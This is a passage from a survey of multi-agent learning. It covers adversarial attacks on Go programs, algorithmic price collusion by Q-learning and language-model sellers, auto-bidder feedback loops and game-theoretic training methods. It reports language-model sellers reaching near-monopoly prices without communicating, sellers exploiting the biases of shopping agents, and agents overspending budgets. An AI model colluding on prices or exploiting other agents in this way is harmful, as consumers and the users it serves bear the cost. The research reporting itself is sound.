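The objection that attacks take too much computing is stronger in some cases than in others. The ring attack took about 2,200 days of work on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. That would deter a hobbyist but not a large company. The first attack on KataGo needed only 20 such days, and the robot attack took less than a day on ordinary processors. Finding weaknesses may also come to require less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't train a rival but searches for situations a policy handles badly, although an attacker would still have to bring those situations about.

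An attacker also needs to run the search only once. After Pelrine learned the ring attack, he could use it without any computing power and teach it to others.

Exploitability ignores these costs, so Tseng and colleagues also ask how much computing power it takes to train a successful rival. By this measure, a defence can be worthwhile even if it leaves some weakness, as long as finding the weakness costs more than a rival could gain from it. They also suggest updating the policy while attackers are still learning to beat it. Attackers would then have no fixed target, but a rival who worked out how the updates respond to its play could try to steer them, as in the attacks on no-regret learners.

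## Learning algorithms in pricing, auctions and trading

Shops, advertisers and traders increasingly leave decisions to programs that react to each other. Two competing sellers play a mixed-motive game much like the prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does than if both do.

### Two Q-learning sellers

In the best-known experiment on pricing programs, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs sell similar products in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1 to make. At prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller $i$ sold

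$$q_i=\frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)}+e^{4(2-p_2)}+1}$$

and earned $(p_i-1)q_i$. In the one-round equilibrium, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338 on each. At that price, either seller could earn about 0.41 for one period by cutting its price to 1.66.

Each program chose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so it had 225 states and 3,375 values to learn. The programs had no information about demand and could not communicate. They chose prices at random less and less often, falling to about 2% of the time after a million periods.

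Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the *profit gain*,

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the sellers' average profit after learning, $\pi_N$ the equilibrium profit and $\pi_M$ the monopoly profit. It averaged 85% in the main case and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. With three sellers it was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the other seller dropped to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, the cut was unprofitable for the seller that made it. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. As further evidence, the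 profit gain fell to 16% when the programs gave little weight to future profits, which is when punishment should stop working.

### High prices without threats

Many economists reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. Prices can also stay high because pricing algorithms never learn that undercutting would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices in this way, because a Q-learner updates its estimate for a price only when it charges that price.

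Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a related effect in Q-learners with no memory of past moves, which therefore cannot retaliate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these learners may cooperate for long stretches. Eventually one tries defecting, earns 5 instead of 3, and keeps defecting. The other soon defects too, and both now earn 1. Their estimates of the value of defection fall quickly because they update them every round, while their estimates for cooperation stay high because they rarely try it. Cooperation soon looks better to both, and the cycle starts again. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. It disappears if the learners update their estimates for all actions at the same speed.

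Programs can even reach high prices while ignoring each other completely. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers that each looked for the best price as if they had no competitor. A seller charging $p$ against a rival charging $r$ sold $0.48-0.9p+0.6r$ units at no cost. If $r$ stays fixed, the best price is $(0.48+0.6r)/1.8$, which gives an equilibrium price of 0.40. But if the rival's price always happens to move with the seller's own, the seller observes a profit of

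$$p(0.48-0.9p+0.6p)=p(0.48-0.3p)$$

which is highest at 0.80, the monopoly price. Customers seem much less sensitive to price than they are, because the rival raises its price at the same time.

In a study by Hansen and colleagues, two sellers used an algorithm that tries prices in a systematic order, depending on past profits. When profits were noisy, the sellers' experiments were uncorrelated and prices settled near 0.40. When there was little noise, the experiments became correlated and prices rose to about 0.80, although either seller could then have raised its profit by a third by cutting its price to 0.53. The researchers confirmed the cause by making the sellers experiment at random, which brought prices back to 0.40 at every noise level.

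*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that high prices can also arise when one seller commits to a price and the other is a no-regret learner. In Hansen and colleagues' market, a seller who commits to 0.46 leads such a rival to settle at 0.42. Both earn more than they would at 0.40, although neither makes a threat. Commitment cannot explain Calvano and colleagues' result, because both of their sellers learned their prices rather than committing to one.

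### Testing the punishment account

The price drop after a forced price cut is weak evidence of punishment on its own. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) showed that strategies with no punishment scheme can produce the same pattern. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that a forced price rise also sets off a price war. This does not rule out a punishment rule, which could in principle react to any departure from the usual prices, but it would be odd to punish a competitor for becoming more cooperative.

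In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most thorough tests so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, then switched learning off. Prices averaged 67% of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price, and forcing a price cut produced the familiar pattern.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for a period | The rival cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
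| Force one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Pair sellers from different training runs | Average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to monopoly |
| Give a seller a rival that keeps prices high until undercut, then charges the equilibrium price for ever | 77% of sellers undercut it within four periods |
| Calculate each seller's most profitable reply to its partner's fixed strategy | It would earn 17.5% more on average |

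The last result weakens the punishment account the most. A seller that cut its price once and then returned to its old strategy lost money in 92% of pairs, so the partner's reaction does make the simplest deviation unprofitable. But a seller that planned several moves ahead could usually have profited, and both sellers were playing a best response in only one pair. The sellers had stopped exploring before they found these plans.

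Calvano and colleagues reported that about half their pairs of algorithms were in equilibrium at the prices the algorithms actually charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check covered only one price change at a time, so it would miss a profitable plan that requires several changes.

The return to high prices was also weak evidence of motive. In 89% of pairs, all 225 possible states eventually led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the sellers would have returned after any disturbance. Pairs with random strategies returned 70% of the time, though more slowly. The failure with new partners is harder to interpret, because two sellers might each punish undercutting but be used to different prices. However, prices fell just as far when the researchers matched sellers that were used to the same price.

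These tests cover one simulated market and one simple kind of learner. The researchers trained most sellers for a fixed two million steps, rather than until their strategies stopped changing. When they trained five pairs to Calvano and colleagues' standard, the best reply still gained 10.4%.

### German petrol stations

Companies rarely reveal what software they use, so field evidence is scarce. The main study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), covers petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, which gives researchers and pricing programs detailed data on competitors' prices.

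The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, a method two of them describe in Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They checked whether a station began changing prices more often, reacting faster to competitors, or responding differently to oil prices and the weather. If the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures fell within the same four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them from around the middle of 2017.

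Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. To deal with this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an *instrument*, a variable that predicts whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margins. The estimates were:

- Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale cost, by about 15% on average.
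- Stations with no local competitor saw no significant increase.
- In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%.

The instrument would give misleading estimates if brands changed other policies at the same time as they introduced the software. But a general change of policy should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, so the pattern points to weaker competition. The estimates depend on how the researchers identify adopters. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), a working-paper version that used different signs of adoption, classified about 30% of stations as adopters and found an average increase of 9%. The increase in two-station markets where both stations adopted was similar in this version, at 38%.

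The working paper also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. Stations in these markets became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits the idea that the programs gradually learned that undercutting was unprofitable. But the evidence for learning is indirect, because the researchers never saw the programs and people may have adjusted the settings during that year.

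### From simulated sellers to real ones

The German programs cannot have learned the way Calvano and colleagues' sellers did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that petrol prices change about once an hour, while the simulated sellers needed around a million periods, which would take 114 years at that rate. More advanced algorithms can learn high prices much faster, though in that paper they did so only in some runs.

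If a company first trains its program in a simulator, much of what the program learns there applies only to its training partner. When Calvano and colleagues gave their sellers new partners and let them continue learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that was still tens of thousands of periods, or more than a year at one price change an hour.

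Other features of real markets also make high prices harder to sustain. The profit gain fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random. A larger set of possible prices may also make high prices harder to sustain. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations, increasing the number of possible prices from 15 to 100 lowered average prices from 64% to 24% of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. The two measures differ, but prices 24% of the way to monopoly correspond to a profit gain of only about 37%, so most of the disagreement remains. One possible reason is that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million steps.

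*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that companies use Q-learning widely for pricing. Programs designed to keep prices high can also lower them when people are involved. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could leave pricing to a program that charged the monopoly price and answered any undercutting with one round of low prices. Prices were lower than when participants had to set every price themselves. In the laboratory study *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), results varied greatly when people competed against learning programs, because people used very different strategies.

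### Language models that sell, buy and bargain

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they can set prices from the first day without special training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two of them in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each model received past prices, its own sales figures and instructions to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a program.

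The models quickly reached prices well above the equilibrium. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. When the instructions repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, the sellers earned close to monopoly profits. When the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A 2026 revision of the paper found similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and in auctions where the highest bidder pays their own bid.

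The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a price, and those that set higher prices wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this mattered, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced the model's reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The model then set a substantially higher price. This is better evidence about motive than any available for Q-learners, whose tables contain only numbers. The sellers also answered low prices with low prices for several periods. But nobody appears to have calculated whether a well-planned deviation would have been profitable against them, a test that the Q-learning sellers failed.

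Language models can also restrict competition without setting prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a 2024 study in which companies run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. Although they could not communicate, they divided the market by specialising in different goods. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues found that language-model sellers colluded more when they could communicate. They also found large differences between models.

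Sellers can exploit the biases of language models that shop for consumers. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the same biases in shopping agents. Consumers lost money even though the platform and sellers had no agreement with each other. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft found that their shopping agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer.

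In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate purchases with each other. Stronger models got better deals for their users, and some agents spent more than their budget or accepted unreasonable prices. In most of these experiments the models' weights did not change, so the agents adapted only to what they read during the task.

Competition law in most countries targets agreements between companies, so a company that independently adopts a program which learns to charge high prices would not normally break the law. Clark and Ershov discuss a proposal for regulators to test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts. Such a test would miss Hansen and colleagues' sellers, which ignored their competitors' prices. US officials have begun to address programs whose behaviour nobody designed. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department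 said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

### Bidding programs that never settle

Websites sell much of their advertising space by auction. In a *second-price* auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who wants to maximize value minus price does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do, so learning rivals cause few problems. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) recounts that Q-learning bidders reach the competitive outcome in these auctions but collude in first-price auctions by keeping their bids low.

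Many advertisers now use *auto-bidders*, programs that try to win as much value as they can while keeping total spending within a limit, such as the total value of what they win. An auto-bidder multiplies the value of each item by some number and bids the result. It raises this multiplier when it has money to spare and lowers it when it has overspent. For an auto-bidder, bidding the true value is no longer always best, and the best multiplier depends on the other bidders.

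A ring of three advertisers, A, B and C, shows how this can go wrong. Each wins one advertising slot that it values at 1, and is the runner-up for the next advertiser's slot, which it values at 0.5. If A's multiplier is $m_A$, then B pays $0.5m_A$ for its slot and adjusts its own multiplier by

$$m_B\leftarrow m_B+\eta(1-0.5m_A)$$

C responds to B in the same way, and A responds to C. If all three multipliers are 2, each bidder spends exactly what it is allowed to. If A's multiplier then rises slightly, B overspends and lowers its multiplier, which makes C's slot cheaper, so C raises its multiplier. This makes A's slot more expensive, so A lowers its multiplier, and the disturbance goes round the ring again with the opposite sign. With a step size of 0.1, the swings grow by about 2.6% a round, doubling every 27 rounds, until one of the bidders bids too little to keep its slot. With smaller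 steps, the swings still grow, but more slowly.

When only two advertisers compete, each sets the other's price, and a small lead in the bid multiplier grows. The advertiser with the higher multiplier raises its rival's price, so the rival overspends and cuts its bids, which lowers the price the first advertiser pays.

Paes Leme and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, found both kinds of behaviour, along with more complicated cycles. They also proved that networks of auto-bidders can imitate logic gates, the building blocks of computer circuits. Predicting what a large group of auto-bidders will do could therefore be very difficult in the worst case. These results are about models and don't show how often real advertising auctions become unstable. The survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) describes conditions under which bidding settles,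 for example when bidders have fixed budgets and their spending responds to changes in bids in a sufficiently regular way.

### Feedback between fixed rules

Pricing programs can destabilise a market even if they don't learn. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers offering the same textbook about flies for more than a million dollars. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Both prices rose by about 27% a day until one passed $23 million.

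Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, showed that simple, fixed rules for reacting to competitors' prices can also raise equilibrium prices, even if nobody colludes. If a company's program always follows a competitor's price cuts, for instance, the competitor has less reason to make them. The German petrol stations' price matching could therefore have raised margins even if the software had stopped learning before the stations installed it.

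The most famous case of feedback between trading programs is the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010. The two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, described it in their joint report *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., when the market was already volatile, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

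*High-frequency traders*, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If each contract the program sold had changed hands more than 11 times within a minute, those trades alone would have made its sales grow from one minute to the next.

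The futures price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The fall spread to individual shares, and investors made over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% above or below those of moments earlier. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later examined the records of individual trades. They found that high-frequency traders had behaved much as on the three previous days. These traders did not cause the crash, but they contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants as prices fell. Neither account depends on programs learning during the crash.

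Learning programs could also cause trouble in financial markets. Q-learning's slowness is less of an obstacle there because, as Calvano and colleagues note, traders' programs could interact millions of times within days or even hours. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which simulated Q-learning traders kept their profits above the competitive level. A five-second pause in trading would do little to lower those profits, because the traders' estimates would be the same when trading resumed.

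## Training methods that prepare an agent for rivals

Many of the agents in earlier sections did well only against the opponents they had trained with. Q-learning sellers lost most of their high prices when they met new partners, and a Go program that beats professionals lost to a player that amateurs can beat. Designers can try to prevent this by training an agent to earn an acceptable amount against any rival, rather than as much as possible against familiar ones.

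*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual aim of high average earnings is hard to use. A policy's average earnings depend on who its opponents are, and a designer may be unable to find out how often each kind will appear. Preparing for the worst opponent removes the need to know this.

### What an equilibrium policy guarantees

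Let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be the learner's average payoff when it plays policy $\pi$ and the rival plays $\sigma$. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions and a finite length, the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, gives

$$\max_\pi\min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)=\min_\sigma\max_\pi u(\pi,\sigma)=v$$

The left side is the highest payoff the learner can guarantee without knowing the rival's policy. The middle is the lowest payoff the rival can hold the learner to. Both equal $v$, the *value* of the game.

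An equilibrium policy guarantees the learner at least this value. If $\pi^*$ and $\sigma^*$ form an equilibrium, the rival can't gain by switching from $\sigma^*$. Her gains are the learner's losses, so $u(\pi^*,\sigma)\ge u(\pi^*,\sigma^*)=v$ for every policy $\sigma$ she might choose. This holds even if she knows the learner's policy, as long as she can't see its random choices in advance.

It also doesn't matter if the game has several equilibria. Suppose the learner plays its policy from one equilibrium and the rival plays hers from another. The learner's policy guarantees it at least $v$, and the rival's policy limits the learner to at most $v$, so the learner earns exactly $v$.

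The drawback is that the learner doesn't adapt to a weak rival, as with the even mix in matching pennies. In more complicated games, an equilibrium policy profits from some of a rival's mistakes, such as folding a winning poker hand, but it doesn't adjust to exploit them further. Rudolph and colleagues note that in complex games even a policy with low but positive exploitability tends to beat its opponents reliably.

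*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) reports this trade-off in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. The method that ended closest to equilibrium won less against a set of fixed programs than did methods trained against a range of opponents.

### Self-play and its cycles

In the simplest form of self-play, an agent always practises against the latest copy of itself. The opponent is then about as strong as the agent, and nobody has to supply examples of good play. But when players move at the same time or hide information from each other, self-play can cycle through the same strategies without steadily improving.

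Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent starts by always showing rock and repeatedly learns a full best response to its latest copy. It switches to paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new policy beats the previous one in every round, so training appears to make steady progress. Yet every policy is as exploitable as possible, because some opponent can beat it in every round. With small updates, the agent circles the equilibrium instead of jumping between actions.

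One fix is the self-play version of fictitious play, which stores every policy and trains each new one as a best response to an even mixture of all the earlier ones. The finished agent picks one stored policy at random before each game. In rock-paper-scissors, if training starts from rock and keeps the current action when best responses tie, the agent can lose up to 0.3 a round with 10 stored policies, 0.08 with 100 and 0.026 with 1,000. Reducing the loss this way is slow if each new policy takes days of reinforcement learning.

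### Adding best responses to a population

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, chooses the mixture more carefully:

1. Start with one policy for each player, such as choosing actions at random.
2. Play every combination of stored policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player chooses a stored policy, and calculate a mixture for each player, for example an equilibrium.
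4. Freeze the other players' mixtures and train a new policy against them.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2.

Because the opponents stay fixed during step 4, the learner faces a stationary environment and can use any single-agent algorithm. Fictitious play is the special case in which step 3 always gives equal weight to every stored policy.

In rock-paper-scissors, a PSRO population that starts with rock adds paper, the best response to it. The equilibrium of the game restricted to rock and paper is always to play paper, so PSRO adds scissors next. The population now covers the full game, whose equilibrium mixes the three actions equally. PSRO therefore needs three policies, while fictitious play needs thousands to get close. But those three policies include every action in the game, and Lanctot and colleagues point out that PSRO can end up listing every action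 in other games too. A game like Go has far too many policies to list.

The payoff table also grows exponentially with the number of players. If each player has ten stored policies, the table has 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five. Lanctot and colleagues also built a version without the table, which trains a fixed number of levels of policies in parallel, each against slightly outdated copies of the levels below.

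In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the reinforcement learning in step 4 with a language model that writes each best response as a program. People can then read the policies, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network.

### Partners from different training runs

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much independent learners depend on the agents they trained with. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, then paired each agent with partners from the other runs.

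In the main task, laser tag, two agents with a limited view moved around a maze. An agent earned a point by hitting its opponent twice with a beam, and the opponent then returned to a starting position without losing any points. The researchers recorded the two agents' combined reward per episode. They also tested ten levels of policies trained with the parallel version of PSRO.

| Task and training method | Reward with training partner | Reward with partner from another run | Loss |
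|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map, independent | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small map, population | 28.2 | 26.6 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, larger map, independent | 20.2 | 5.7 | 71.7% |
| Laser tag, larger map, population | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15.0% |
| Collecting apples, independent | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% |
| Reaching destinations, independent | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2.2% |

Although the independent learners had trained under identical conditions, they lost almost three quarters of their reward when paired with a new partner on the larger map. Population training removed most of this loss but lowered the reward with familiar partners by about 7%. Most of the benefit came early. On the larger map, three levels cut the loss to 24.6%, and five levels cut it to 15.6%. Agents lost almost no reward on the last two tasks, presumably because each could do its job without adjusting to the other.

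These partners were unfamiliar to the agent, but none had trained to beat it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the worst case.

A population also helps only if its members differ in the right ways. In a shared control task, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that the performance of agents trained with two standard kinds of population depended on how their partners had been generated. This wasn't true of agents trained with partners whose reactions were delayed and inconsistent, and those agents did just as well with competent partners. *PopGen* (2026) used a language model to write the training partners as code. In all four test environments, the resulting agents scored higher with new partners than agents trained with neural-network partners. Both papers are about cooperation, where a new partner may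 be clumsy but isn't hostile.

### Minimising regret in poker

*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) usually approaches equilibrium faster than adding best responses. It divides a game into *information states*, each of which contains everything a player knows at one decision, such as her own cards and the bets so far. For each action $a$ in each information state, CFR keeps a running total $R(a)$ of how much more that action would have earned than the current policy. The next policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals:

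$$p(a)=\frac{\max\{R(a),0\}}{\sum_b\max\{R(b),0\}}$$

If the regret totals for raising, calling and folding are 30, 10 and −20, the player raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. If no total is positive, she picks at random. CFR weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the rival's play would lead to that decision if the player herself were trying to reach it. With these weights, low regret at every decision implies low regret in the whole game, so the two players' average policies approach an equilibrium.

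Regret minimisation was a major component of Libratus, which beat champion players at two-player poker in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Libratus made aggressive "overbets" that top players did not use at the time.

Poker involves relatively little hidden information. A player of Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, while the board game Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of pieces (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). The best poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they can't handle Stratego.

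### Regularised learning in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. DeepNash, the program described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned the game by self-play with *regularisation*, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. For a game with one decision each, if $r(a,b)$ is the learner's reward when it plays $a$ and the rival plays $b$, the modified reward is

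$$r'(a,b)=r(a,b)-\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\alpha\ln\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each player receives whatever the other pays, so the game stays zero-sum. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a reference policy for each player and modify the rewards.
2. Let both players learn until their policies settle. The penalty pulls them inwards, so they spiral to a single point instead of circling.
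3. Use the policies they have reached as the new references.

The third step is necessary because the penalty also pulls the players towards the references, so the point they reach is not yet an equilibrium of the original game. In matching pennies with $\alpha=1$, suppose the learner's first reference shows heads 80% of the time and the rival's shows heads half the time. The policies then change as follows:

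| Repetitions | Learner shows heads | Rival shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 51% | 33% |
| 4 | 41% | 50% |
| 8 | 52% | 50% |

The references still circle the equilibrium, but each repetition brings them closer, and once they are near it, each repetition shrinks their distance from it by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. Optimistic updates, described earlier, have a similar effect without a penalty.

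DeepNash used a neural network to approximate these steps. It won 42 of 50 matches against expert human players and at least 97% of its games against other Stratego programs. Even a perfect equilibrium player would lose some games to weak programs, because the guarantee covers its average result and good Stratego play involves bluffs that sometimes fail.

Ataraxos, developed by Sokota and colleagues, has since surpassed DeepNash and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Its training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both. During a game, it estimates what the hidden pieces are, simulates possible moves and adjusts its policy for the current decision.

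Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. He knew it would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games and earned extra money for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Because Niemeijer could look for weaknesses, this is better evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit than a single match would be. But KataGo also beat strong humans for years before a trained rival found its weakness, and Niemeijer got far less practice in 20 games than such a rival gets.

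### Whether specialised methods are necessary

Many researchers believed that ordinary policy gradient methods could not handle games with hidden information, because self-play cycles. Rudolph and colleagues challenge this. They start from *magnetic mirror descent*, a regularised method that chooses its next policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\left[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,q(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\right]$$

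Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of an action, and KL measures how far one policy is from another. The second term pulls the policy towards a reference $\rho$, such as choosing at random, and the last term keeps each update small. Common policy gradient methods such as PPO similarly reward randomness and limit the size of updates. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that these methods had failed in games mainly because researchers had used the wrong settings.

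One study compared seven algorithms in more than 7,000 training runs on five games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. The games were small enough that exploitability could be calculated exactly. Neither PSRO nor the method behind DeepNash outperformed the three generic policy gradient methods, and neither did the methods based on fictitious play and CFR.

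The result suggests that the right amount of regularisation can matter more than a complex algorithm, but it is not conclusive. Four of the five games are similar, each run lasted only 10 million steps, and the researchers tested only one of the dozens of versions of PSRO.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) also succeeded with a plain policy gradient method in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their agent beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, 189–67 and 32–18. The agent played best with a running average of its network's weights, although averaging networks is not guaranteed to work in general.

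### Why the guarantee fails in other games

All these methods aim at an equilibrium because an equilibrium policy is safe in a two-player zero-sum game. In other games, an agent can play its part of an equilibrium and still do badly.

Suppose two agents divide 10 coins by each naming a share. If the shares add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it named. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Naming 7 and 3 is an equilibrium, and so is 3 and 7. If each agent plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, both name 7 and get nothing. Deciding which equilibrium to play is the problem of *equilibrium selection*. Studying the game's payoffs won't solve it, because the agents' positions are identical. An even split is an obvious compromise, but it works only if both agents expect it.

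Preparing for the worst rival doesn't help either, because a rival who always names 10 leaves the learner with nothing whatever it does. Every policy therefore has the same worst-case payoff, zero, which gives the learner no basis for choosing between them.

A third player can break the guarantee even if the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If everybody chooses at random with equal probability, the average payoff is zero and nobody can gain by changing strategy. But if the learner keeps choosing this way while the other two always show heads, it shows tails half the time and loses 1 a round on average. If the other two instead secretly agree on a random side each round, the learner loses that much on average whatever its policy.

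Equilibria are also harder to find in these games. Lanctot and colleagues note that the time to calculate an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game grows only polynomially with the size of its payoff table. For general games the problem is *PPAD-complete*, which means it is among the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution. It is widely believed that no efficient method solves it in general. PSRO may also prepare its policies for the equilibrium it calculated while the other agents play a different one.

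### Language models trained by self-play

Self-play has recently become a way to train language models, often to improve their reasoning rather than their play. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game. One 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

Its play improved too, at least against a fixed opponent. Over the three training games and three new ones, its average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. However, the ordinary instruction-trained version of the same model already won 57.6%, and it did better than the self-play model at negotiation (46.2% against 33.2%). Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to follow the rules and answer in the right format.

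Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. The self-play model won about half its games against its own recent copies throughout training. One would expect this whether or not the model was improving.

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write new zero-sum games and checked each one against a second, independently written version. This produced 336 variants for training. A small model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after it learned from games played by a larger model, and then to 64.9 after self-play. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitation, and the benchmarks do not measure how the model plays against a rival.

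Self-play can also become too easy when a model sets its own problems. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), a single model drifted towards trivial problems, and its answers shrank to about 250 tokens. When a population of models trained together, the problems became more complex and the answers grew to about 1,000 tokens.

Games with partly shared interests need a different training signal. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several language models greedy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. The greedy models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that cooperated too readily.

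Their alternative, Advantage Alignment, is a form of opponent shaping. Let $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ be the two agents' *advantages* in round $t$, which measure how much better things went for each of them than expected. Ordinary training strengthens the first agent's action in proportion to $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment instead uses

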